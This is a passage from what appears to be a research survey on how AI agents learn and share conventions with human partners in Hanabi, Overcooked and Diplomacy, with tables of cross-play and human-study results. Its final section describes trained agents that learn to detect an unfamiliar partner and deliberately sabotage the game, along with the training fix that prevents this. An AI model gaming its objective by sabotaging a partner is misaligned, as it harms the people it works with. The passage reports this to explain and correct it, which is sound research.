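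The lost games suggest that much of the poor cross-play came from situations the agents had never practised. In over 90% of these games, the sequentially trained agent gave a positive value to the play that lost the last life, and negative values to discarding and hinting, which were safe. A difference in conventions could explain why the agent misjudged a card, but not why it predicted that safe moves would lose points. Unfamiliar situations also contributed to poor cross-play in Overcooked.

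### How conventions return in Hanabi

Off-belief learning did slightly better in cross-play than the improved k-level method, though it needs access to the game's simulator. During training, a separate network guesses which hands would fit the past under π0. The software then plays out the next moves from one of these imagined hands instead of the real one. These scores use strict scoring:

| Off-belief level | With own copy | Cross-play | With a partner that favours colour hints | With a partner that favours rank hints |
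|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 |

Level 1 averages almost 21 points without conventions. It has enough information to identify both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. When it plays a card with only the rank identified, the card is usually safe whatever its colour, such as a 1 at the start of the game. It uses up hint tokens quickly, so late in the game it sometimes risks spare lives by playing cards it has no information about.

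The three extra points at level 4 come from conventions, and *Off-Belief Learning* explains how these arise. A level-1 player who wants a card played often has to hint both its colour and its rank. It starts with whichever hint makes the partner more likely to see a playable card, so the order of the hints carries information about the hand. Level-1 players never interpret the order that way, but level-2 players do and can often act after the first hint. The pattern is stronger at higher levels.

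The last two columns show that the resulting conventions suit some partners better than others. From level 2 to level 4, scores rise with the partner that favours colour hints and fall with the one that favours rank hints. Separate training runs produce matching conventions because they start from the same π0, but another partner may have different habits.

Literal play is also risky with such partners. Level 1 does worst with both, probably because it misses what their hints imply and they read too much into its hints. The higher levels also score better than level 1 with clones of human players.

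### Measuring what hints convey beyond their literal content

Scores reveal that two players' conventions clash, but not how much either player uses them. Fukushima and colleagues therefore devised a measure, the convention gap. For each card that someone plays, they calculate how likely it was to fail, using only the literal content of past hints and the cards in view. The gap is the average predicted failure minus the actual failure rate:

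convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂_i − (1/N) Σ y_i.

N is the number of cards played, p̂_i is the literal failure probability of play i, and y_i is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it succeeded. A gap of +20 percentage points means plays failed 20 points less often than expected from the literal information.

In one worked example, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. The player's other cards arrived after those hints and tell them nothing. The player counts the copies that could still be in their hand:

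| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Playable now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight remaining copies would fail, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If people play such cards and fail only one time in ten, they evidently have better information than the literal calculation uses.

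Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal.
3. The player uses only the record of the game, not a tone of voice or a glimpse of the cards.

Under these conditions, the partner's moves would have been equally likely in every deal that fits the record, so they give no reason to favour one deal over another, and the literal probability is the true one. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the second condition. In about two million simulated plays with partners that met this condition, the gap was −0.01 points.

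If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed extra information, but not that the two share a convention. A partner can convey extra information just by preferring to hint playable cards. With such partners, a simple program that plays whatever card the hint points to reached gaps of up to +15.5 points.

A zero gap is equally ambiguous, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to be playable has a gap of zero however much the partner's hints convey. Gaps on different cards can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 partner, its gap was +0.1 points overall but −19.5 points on cards that no hint had touched.

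### People with people and people with programs

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to two-player games from three sources. The games between people came from hanab.live, an online platform. The games between people and programs came from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, which randomly assigned one of three hand-written programs to each game. The first, Outer, plays only cards it knows are safe and gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses each hint by predicting how the person will respond. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as instructions to play or discard. The researchers simulated the third set of games, which were among seven rule-based programs.

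| Whose plays | Partner | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People | All three AI agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based programs | Rule-based programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

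The figure for programs is weak evidence about AI in general. In 82% of their plays the card was certain to succeed, so those plays could not show a gap, and none of the seven programs had learned its strategy by training.

The result for pairs of people is much more informative. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, but the cards people actually chose failed only 5.3% of the time. They were passing over cards with lower literal risk for cards that were in fact safer. However, a community on hanab.live publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so these players probably use more conventions than casual players do. Some players may also have exchanged information through chat or timing, which can't be ruled out from the logs.

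People took similar literal risks with all three AI agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The difference also appears between the same person's games with different agents, so it is not simply due to who played with which agent. Two participants made just over half the human plays, but excluding them hardly changes the result.

Outer's hints gave people slightly more literal information than the other agents' hints did, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities across the person's hand. But only 44% of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with the other two. People seem to have treated a hint as a suggestion to play, which was a reasonable way to interpret hints from Full and Intentional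 but not from Outer.

This is good evidence that an agent does better when its hints mean what people take them to mean. It is weaker evidence that reasoning about intent is necessary, because a program could instead follow a fixed rule of hinting playable cards. A version of Intentional without that reasoning would help separate the two, but nobody has tested one.

### Where people differ from off-belief agents

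The off-belief levels offer a check on the measure, since their training determines how much each can read into a hint. Their gaps rise as expected:

| Off-belief level | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |

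Higher levels play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1. A follow-up from October 2026, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that about three quarters of the level-5 gap comes from plays where the agent plays a card immediately after its partner names the card's colour. If hints are taken literally, such plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail 0.8% of the time. In effect, the agents treat a colour hint as meaning "play this card", which would explain why the higher levels did so well with the partner that favours colour hints.

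Pairs of people have a larger gap than any level, but their games averaged 18.52 points, compared with 24.16 for level 5. The gap measures only how far play departs from literal predictions, and a team that relies heavily on conventions can still waste cards or run out of turns.

In the situations that people and agents share, people's gaps are no closer to those of level 5 than to those of level 2. The most striking difference arises when a hint touches one card and the player responds by playing another. When the hint was a colour, people's gap was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 for level 5. In 193 plays, people played a card that no hint had ever touched. The literal chance of failure for these plays averaged 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed.

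These plays resemble the finesse, in which a player can hint at a red 2 to get a teammate to play a red 1 that the teammate cannot see. The study suggests that off-belief learning may not be able to produce such a signal, because players at each level infer from a hint only what it would mean if a player at the level below had given it. Literal play also gives players no obvious way to decide which unhinted card to play.

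Such plays are rare, however, making up about 4% of human plays and less than 0.5% of level 5's. Their frequency multiplied by their gap accounts for just under half of the 4.5-point difference between people and level 5. Much of the rest comes from cards hinted on earlier turns and from rank hints, where people also have larger gaps.

A second collection of 1,858 human games shows the same pattern, with an overall gap of +27.62. The games come from the same platform and community, so they confirm that these players use such signals but not that other people do.

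### Blocking the agents' conventions

The follow-up study tested how much the team's score depends on situations with a large gap, since the gap alone does not show this. Whenever a level-5 agent chose a certain kind of play, the software substituted the agent's next-best move. Blocking any common play disrupts a game, so the researchers also blocked random plays equally often for comparison.

Stopping both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint lowered the score by 2.03 points. The agents still had the information from the hint, and they made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Forbidding them from ever playing cards known only by colour lowered the score by 5.77 points.

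The researchers then blocked the eight finer-grained situations that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. Blocking the most important situation alone lowered the score by 0.39 points, while equally frequent random blocking lowered it by 0.27. When one situation was blocked, the agents could usually convey or act on the same information in another way, but they had fewer alternatives when many were blocked.

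These losses are small compared with those from pairing agents whose conventions conflict. The level-4 agent's score fell from 24.10 with its own copy to 14.46 with the partner that favours rank hints. Blocking several conventions lowers the score less because the partner still understands the agent's remaining signals.

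## Learning the conventions people already use

Off-belief learning uses no human data, so it teaches agents human conventions only where the game happens to favour them. An agent has to learn any other human conventions it needs from records of human play.

Designers have used records of human play in four ways. They train the agent to copy people, use a few observations to guide self-play, train the agent to play a best response to a clone of human players, or have it maximise its score with a penalty for departing from human play.

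Copying human players does not optimise the score. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate Hanabi players, using about 235,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena. The model predicted 63.6% of the moves in games it had not seen. Paired with a copy of itself, it averaged 19.72 points, more than the human average of 15.88, because it always chose the most probable move and so presumably avoided many of the players' occasional mistakes. Copying fails badly with little data. A model trained on fewer than 2,000 games may play sensibly for a few turns, but one odd move can take it into a situation its training games don't cover.

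### Steering self-play with a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, manage with far less data by assuming that the group already follows some convention. Countless policies fit twenty observed moves, but few of those policies form an equilibrium. A designer could in principle list every equilibrium and pick the one that best fits the observations. Since that is impractical in a large game, their method trains all the players together as usual and rewards them for matching the recorded actions. Each player's policy π maximises

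expected score + λ Σ log π(a | s).

The sum is over the recorded pairs, each pairing a situation s with the action a that a group member took in it, and λ sets the weight given to these records.

The records should help training find an equilibrium of the game without creating new ones. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are all A and all B. If a designer forces one player to choose A, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B.

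Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem covers training in which the records only set the starting point, and the players then take turns switching to a best response. It applies to games where this process always settles down and where a partner moving closer to a convention never gives the other player reason to move away from it. In such games, using the records never prevents training from reaching the group's convention when it would have reached it without them, and some records let it succeed from starting points where it would otherwise have failed. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which used neural networks and kept λ fixed at 1.

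In the first experiment, ten agents drove around a grid to reach goals and lost points for collisions. In some training runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. A new agent could learn the group's side of the road from twenty observations, two for each driver, but a clone trained on the same observations could not drive.

In the second experiment, a speaker sent one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, so 6,840 codes were possible. Copying worked for the speaker, who needs only three symbols, but failed for the listener, who also has to navigate. Steered self-play worked for both.

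The third was a hunting game in which two agents could collect plants worth 1 point or step onto a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play training never discovered joint hunting, because hunting alone earns nothing and an untrained partner seldom joins in. With a moderate number of records from a hunting partner, steered agents often learned to hunt, which is a better convention than self-play finds.

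These results support treating conventions as more than a pattern in data. Twenty observations did not help a behavioural clone, but they were enough for an agent that assumed the group was also coordinated in situations it had not observed. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested only with trained agents, which had settled on one convention. The assumption may hold less well for human groups, because people make mistakes and a population can mix several conventions.

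### Training with a clone

A best response to a clone of human play accounts for human partners' mistakes, since the clone makes them too. In Overcooked, the agent Carroll and colleagues trained with a clone did better with people than agents trained in self-play. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a similar approach in Hanabi that used only 376 recorded decisions, all Kantack's own.

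Kantack's agent rated each move on twelve hand-picked factors, such as the chance of playing a playable card. Several factors described the common human habit of using a hint to single out a playable card. One version used weights fitted to one player's recorded decisions and predicted 64.2% of them. Another used weights chosen to score well when playing with the first. In an internal contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the second version averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with, the best result of seven agents. One player's record was probably so useful because Kantack had built a human convention into the factors before training.

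Hu and colleagues identify two weaknesses of this approach. Clones often play worse than strong players, so an agent trained with one may not learn to take advantage of a strong partner. A clone also has no sensible reaction to moves that people never make. During training, the agent can find a strange move that happens to push the clone into a better action but would confuse a person.

Their own best response averaged 23.19 with the clone, and they take this as a sign that the best response had learned to exploit the clone's quirks. The score alone isn't enough to establish this, because a skilled partner would also raise a weak player's score by playing well.

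### Paying for departures from human play

A penalty discourages such strange moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, have each player maximise

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where π is the agent's policy and τ is a clone of human play. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from τ. For each action, divide the agent's probability of choosing it by the clone's and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the actions the agent chooses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the agent often does what the clone would almost never do.

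For a single decision, let Q(a) be the score the agent expects after action a. The best policy then chooses a with probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people give a familiar hint 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the agent's expected score is 20 points after the familiar hint and 21 after the unusual one. With λ = 10, the agent gives the unusual hint about 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 almost always. An agent with a large λ therefore imitates people, while one with a very small λ maximizes only its expected score.

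When two actions have the same expected score, the penalty makes the agent choose between them in the same proportions as people do. Other-play instead handles such ties by avoiding arbitrary choices.

The penalty lowers the agent's predicted score but can raise the team's actual score. The agent's predictions are least reliable for moves that people never make, because the clone's reactions to those moves are guesswork. The penalty keeps the agent close to human play, where the clone is accurate.

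In self-play, the penalty can also determine which convention emerges. Suppose people choose B nine times in ten in the game where the reward is 10 if both players choose A, 8 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Two copies train together, and the penalty applies to both. With λ = 1, they can still settle on A, because once one copy almost always chooses A, the other loses too much by choosing B. With λ = 3, the only stable outcome is for each copy to choose B about 99% of the time.

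### Human-regularised play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues used the penalty at three stages of building an agent called piKL3:

1. **A better model of people.** Starting from the clone, they let both players search ahead for better moves while paying a penalty for departing from the clone. They varied λ from game to game to imitate players of different strength, generated 250,000 games and trained a new model on them. With its own copy, this model scored between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ.
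2. **A best response to that model.** They trained an agent with the new model as its partner and a small penalty, mainly to break near-ties in favour of what people do.
3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the finished agent simulates what might follow. A high penalty keeps it close to the policy from the second stage unless the simulations reveal a serious mistake, as can happen in situations it has never practised.

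The comparison agent was the ordinary best response to the original clone. In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for over 500 hours. The order was random, and nobody knew who their partner was. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
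|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

In this table, human experts scored far higher than either agent when paired with other experts, and far lower when paired with beginners. Their skill was the same in both cases, but other experts knew their conventions and beginners mostly did not. Beginners also play less well, which lowers every score in their row, yet both agents averaged over five points more with them than the experts did. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and that the agents suit ordinary players better because they were trained on data from such players. The groups are small, with standard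 errors of two points or more in most cells.

The experiment provides no evidence that piKL3 is better than the simpler agent. The overall difference is well within the margin of error, and most of it comes from the two newcomers. Without them, the averages would be 17.44 and 17.35.

In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with and earning $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the best response (p = 0.097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response (p = 0.058). Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for significance. Hu and colleagues could not afford to test the three stages separately, so any real advantage might come from the search or the stronger partner model instead of from closeness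 to human play.

### Diplomacy

The clearest evidence that self-play can miss human conventions comes from Diplomacy, a game that is not purely cooperative. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, and they all write their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly, so allies have to expect the same plan.

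Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. The same method beat top players at a two-player version, where players have nobody to ally with. In the seven-player game, they placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

| Lone player | Six other players | Lone player's share |
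|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each fell below an equal share when playing alone among copies of the other, which would be surprising if DORA were simply stronger. Two training runs of DORA were also incompatible with each other. DORA still scored 22.8% among copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games, so skill can partly make up for a mismatch. These results fit a clash of conventions, but a lone agent also faces positions that rarely came up in its training, which may lower its score too.

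The 2022 study then tested the penalty in games with people. Its agents, called Diplodocus, trained through self-play that penalized departures from a model imitating human play. Training modeled players as having different values of λ, with some sticking closely to human habits and others mostly pursuing points. In play, Diplodocus used a low λ for its own moves, so it could depart further from human habits while still predicting human-like play from others.

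In 200 games, 62 people played in groups of six with one unidentified agent. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, compared with 23% for a best response to a clone and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. In a skill rating of the 43 participants with at least five games, the agents ranked first, third, sixth and thirty-second.

Human data clearly helped, but the best response accounts for most of the improvement over DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate the best response from Diplodocus. The difference was clear in matches among a mixed field of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and the best response scored 18%.

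Those matches also show that starting from human play is not enough. An agent that began as a clone and then trained without a penalty scored only 15%, and its moves became less like people's as training went on.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, and the human proxies in earlier Hanabi papers were private. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a common test with human proxies that other researchers can play against online but cannot download. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, in which players used a taught system called the H-Group conventions. They released only 3,079 of the games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) to encourage methods that need little human data.

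Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies for each number of players by training clones on the full collection of human games and then improving the clones in self-play. A KL penalty discouraged the proxies from abandoning moves that the clones would make. The researchers report that Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had already applied the same idea to driving and found that penalising departures from human data produces policies compatible with human drivers.

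Self-play mainly reduced how often the clones lost all their lives. Before it, the two-player clones did so in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. The finished proxies did so in less than 0.4% of games. The proxies' average scores were 22.55 and 22.97 with two players, and 20.88 and 21.21 with three.

Several checks suggest that the proxies still play like the people in the data:

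- They cooperate well with the original clones, apart from some games that fail completely.
- With two players, they predict 63% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clones. With three, the figures are 44% and 51%.
- They know about as much about the cards they play as people do, and they give hints about as often.
- In one game that the researchers annotated move by move, 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions.

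Without the penalty, training from the same clones produced agents that scored poorly even with copies of themselves and could not work with the proxies.

Anyone entering the challenge registers beforehand and gets one run of 1,000 games for each number of players. The initial leaderboard gives these scores with the proxies:

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
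|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play, trained with varied partners | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
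| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *For comparison: the proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |
| *For comparison: best response to a clone of the full data* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games per entry. The agents that used human data had only the released games, except for those in the two comparison rows, which used the full collection. Off-belief learning is missing from the three-player test because the researchers had no trained three-player agent.

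With two players, the winning agent used no human data. This counts against the idea that an agent must learn from human data to work with people, but off-belief agents may already share the most useful human convention, which is to treat a colour hint as a request to play the card. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports nearly equal convention gaps for plays made immediately after such a hint, 40.9 percentage points for people and 40.3 for level-5 agents.

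The last row shows how much a larger dataset could help. A best response to a clone of the full collection scored 22.59, 1.55 points above off-belief learning and almost as much as the proxies scored with one another. But the proxies were built from the same games, so this is close to the score of an agent that trained with its test partner. A designer whose agent will play with real people can't expect that.

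An agent could predict human moves better than another and still score much worse. Among the agents limited to the released two-player games, the clone predicted 46% of human moves but scored only 2.12 with the proxies, while the best response predicted 25% and scored 19.41. The clone scored poorly because it lacked the skill to recover from unfamiliar situations.

### Do the proxies stand in for people?

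Dizdarević and colleagues call testing the proxies with people the ultimate validation, but they have not done it. Until someone does, a score with the proxies is indirect evidence about people, and there are at least three reasons to treat it with caution.

First, a proxy may not react to a strange partner as a person would. The proxies improved by playing with their own copies, and most of the games they learned from were between people who shared conventions. Neither kind of play shows how a person responds to a partner who keeps giving misleading hints. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the proxies' networks remember the whole game and can therefore adjust to a partner with different conventions, but the networks also need examples to learn how people adjust. This limitation matters most for the weaker agents on the leaderboard, whose partners face misleading hints most often.

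The second is that the proxies represent one community. That community's two-player games averaged 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 for the BoardGameArena games that Hu and colleagues used. The gap partly reflects how each group of researchers selected games, but the players clearly differ too. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the H-Group system is a large collection of techniques that people mix and adapt, so the data contain many styles. Even so, an agent could do well with the proxies and badly with a beginner, as the human experts did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

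Third, cloning may lose conventions that people use only rarely. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* tested this by training one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and another on the same number of games between level-5 off-belief agents. The clone trained on human games lost every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers paired each clone with a level-5 agent instead.

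The human clone kept the common convention but seemed to lose the rarer ones. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint about that card, it failed 59.9 points less often than predicted from literal information, similar to level 5's 56.8. When a colour hint touched one card and the clone played another, it failed 5.7 points more often than predicted, while people fail 61.3 points less often. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time. The clone of level-5 play kept most of its source's pattern, so the small number of games cannot fully explain the loss.

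The choice of partner makes this result hard to interpret. People succeed with such plays because their partner means the hint that way, and level-5 agents almost never do. Even a clone that had learned the human convention perfectly would play the wrong cards in response to a level-5 agent's hints. The clone of level-5 play did not fail in the same way, but it had no such convention to misapply. Pairing the human clone with a partner who uses these signals would show whether it had lost the convention.

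The challenge's own proxies also learned from far more games and had further training, and the researchers did not test them. In their experiments with level-5 play, clones became more faithful as the number of games grew from 1,858 to 20,000, so the proxies may have kept conventions that the small clone lost. The published checks can't show whether they did, because plays in which a hint about one card prompts a player to play another are so rare that a proxy could get all of them wrong and still match people's average behaviour closely.

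## Partners with different conventions: following, adapting and leading

An agent that has learned one group's conventions can still fail with people outside that group, as Hanabi experts did with beginners. In Coordination Ring, for example, if 70% of people prefer to go clockwise and the rest anticlockwise, an agent that always goes clockwise clashes with 30% of people, however well it predicts the average person. An agent that waits to see which way the person goes, then goes the same way, avoids these clashes with only a short delay.

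People follow different conventions in this kitchen. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, generated eight conventions for it and trained a classifier to identify which one best fitted each moment of play. They applied the classifier to games between 25 people and one of their agents. One convention best fitted 20 people, another fitted three and a third fitted two, but nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The agent's moves partly shaped these games, so the counts are only a rough guide to how people would play with one another.

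### Fictitious co-play

Most attempts to prepare an agent for such variety train it with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced the best-known method, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that reached half its final score, and the finished agent.
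2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent as a best response to all of them, with a randomly drawn partner in each game.

Finished agents from separate runs may have settled on different conventions, such as moving in opposite directions around the ring. Earlier versions of these agents stand in for less skilled people. Since the frozen partners never adapt to the new agent, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so it can use what the partner has done so far in the game.

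Strouse and colleagues also trained an agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows each agent's average deliveries per game across the five kitchens, when playing with test partners that neither agent had trained with.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varying skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
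| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues trained one agent with only four self-play partners and earlier versions of those partners. It made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, far more than the agent trained with 32 finished partners. The finished partners already had whatever conventions their 32 training runs produced, so practice with those conventions alone was poor preparation. Much of the benefit of fictitious co-play therefore seems to come from practice with partners who stand still, dawdle or make mistakes. This is at least as consistent with agents failing in unfamiliar situations as it is with a clash of conventions.

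The method also worked well with people. In the main experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen. Their teams made more deliveries with the fictitious co-play agent than with an agent trained in self-play, one from a population of 32 agents that trained together, or one trained with a clone of human play (p < 0.001 for each). People also scored much lower with the agent that had trained only with finished partners. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured the fictitious co-play agent over all the others, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047).

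Participants often stood still. Clones and half-trained partners also do this a lot, but self-play agents rarely encounter it in training. In kitchens with two pots, people used both almost equally, and so did the fictitious co-play agent. The other agents strongly preferred one pot. Carroll and colleagues' agents had the same habit, which left them waiting in the wrong place. An agent can evidently match a human habit without human data if its training partners differ enough that a fixed preference would lower its score.

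The comparison with the clone-trained agent is less convincing because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and split them between the clone used in training and the proxy used in tests. A later study with more human data reached a different result.

### When people want something the score does not reward

All the partners in fictitious co-play learn to maximise the game's score, although some do it badly, so the agent doesn't train with partners who prefer a lower-scoring approach. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed this problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen they built called Distant Tomato. A team there can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomato soup takes much more walking. Every partner in the fictitious co-play population learned to make onion soup. When a person started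 filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless. Training more partners with the same goal would probably not help, since they too would prefer onions.

Yu and colleagues therefore gave some partners a hidden reward of their own:

hidden reward = w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

The events included picking up an ingredient and delivering a soup. The weights were random, so one partner might gain points for every tomato it handled while another lost points for touching a dish. Each of these partners trained alongside an agent that pursued the ordinary score. The researchers discarded partners whose event counts were nearly the same and combined the rest with an equal number of ordinary partners. The final agent then trained with this mixed pool to maximize the ordinary score.

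They prove that for any fixed rule linking what a person sees to what they do, some hidden reward makes that rule the person's half of an equilibrium. This result is weaker than it seems, because someone whose hidden reward is always zero has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so every policy qualifies. In practice, the method covers only preferences that the designer's list of events can express. The theorem also doesn't apply to people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

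In Distant Tomato, the hidden-reward agent averaged 277.9 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. The fictitious co-play agent averaged 15.6, and two agents trained with more varied populations averaged 20.1 and 23.3. In the onion-only kitchens, the differences were small with partners trained to imitate human play from games without tomatoes.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 people and assigned each to one of five kitchens. Participants first played freely and ranked the agents, then tried to score as high as possible. In free play, they clearly preferred the hidden-reward agent. When they tried to score, teams with this agent did about as well as teams with the other three in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and better in Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, another new kitchen, teams averaged 382.5 points with it and between 316.8 and 323.5 with the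 others, mainly because it also used the middle pot. None of the agents in the study was trained with human data.

In Distant Tomato, only the hidden-reward agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone else had started, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, about the same as fictitious co-play's 344, so preparing for unusual preferences barely lowered its score.

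A person's taste for tomatoes isn't a convention, because it doesn't depend on what their partner does, but it leaves the agent with much the same task. A half-filled pot of tomatoes is worth finishing with tomatoes, whether the person put them there out of habit, by agreement or because they dislike onions. The hidden-reward agent goes along with the preference because this raises the score, and gives no separate weight to the person getting what they want.

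### Different conventions without sabotage

Training partners with different random seeds does not reliably produce different conventions, since separate runs often settle on the same one. One remedy is to reward partners for acting differently from one another, but partners can act differently without following incompatible conventions. For example, two cooks who take different paths to the same pot differ in most of their moves and still work together perfectly. Sarkar and colleagues instead count two conventions as different when a player following one scores badly with a player following the other.

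Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions one at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. Each new convention πₙ then maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π\*) + β J_M(πₙ, π\*),

where π\* is the earlier convention that works best with πₙ. The first term rewards a good score with a copy, and the second penalises a good score with π\*. The third, called mixed-play, prevents a form of cheating.

Without mixed-play, an agent can learn to identify its partner and sabotage the game if the partner is not its copy. For example, it might leave a plate in an odd place at the start. Its copy will pick up the plate, and the two will cook normally. If the partner ignores the plate, the agent is being rewarded for a low score, so it does nothing for the rest of the game. The two conventions then look incompatible even though both agents would cook in the same way.

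In mixed-play, each player's moves are drawn at random from πₙ or π\* until a point that the players aren't told about. After that, both players follow πₙ and are rewarded for scoring well. An agent that sees its partner ignore its plate can therefore no longer conclude that sabotage will be rewarded.

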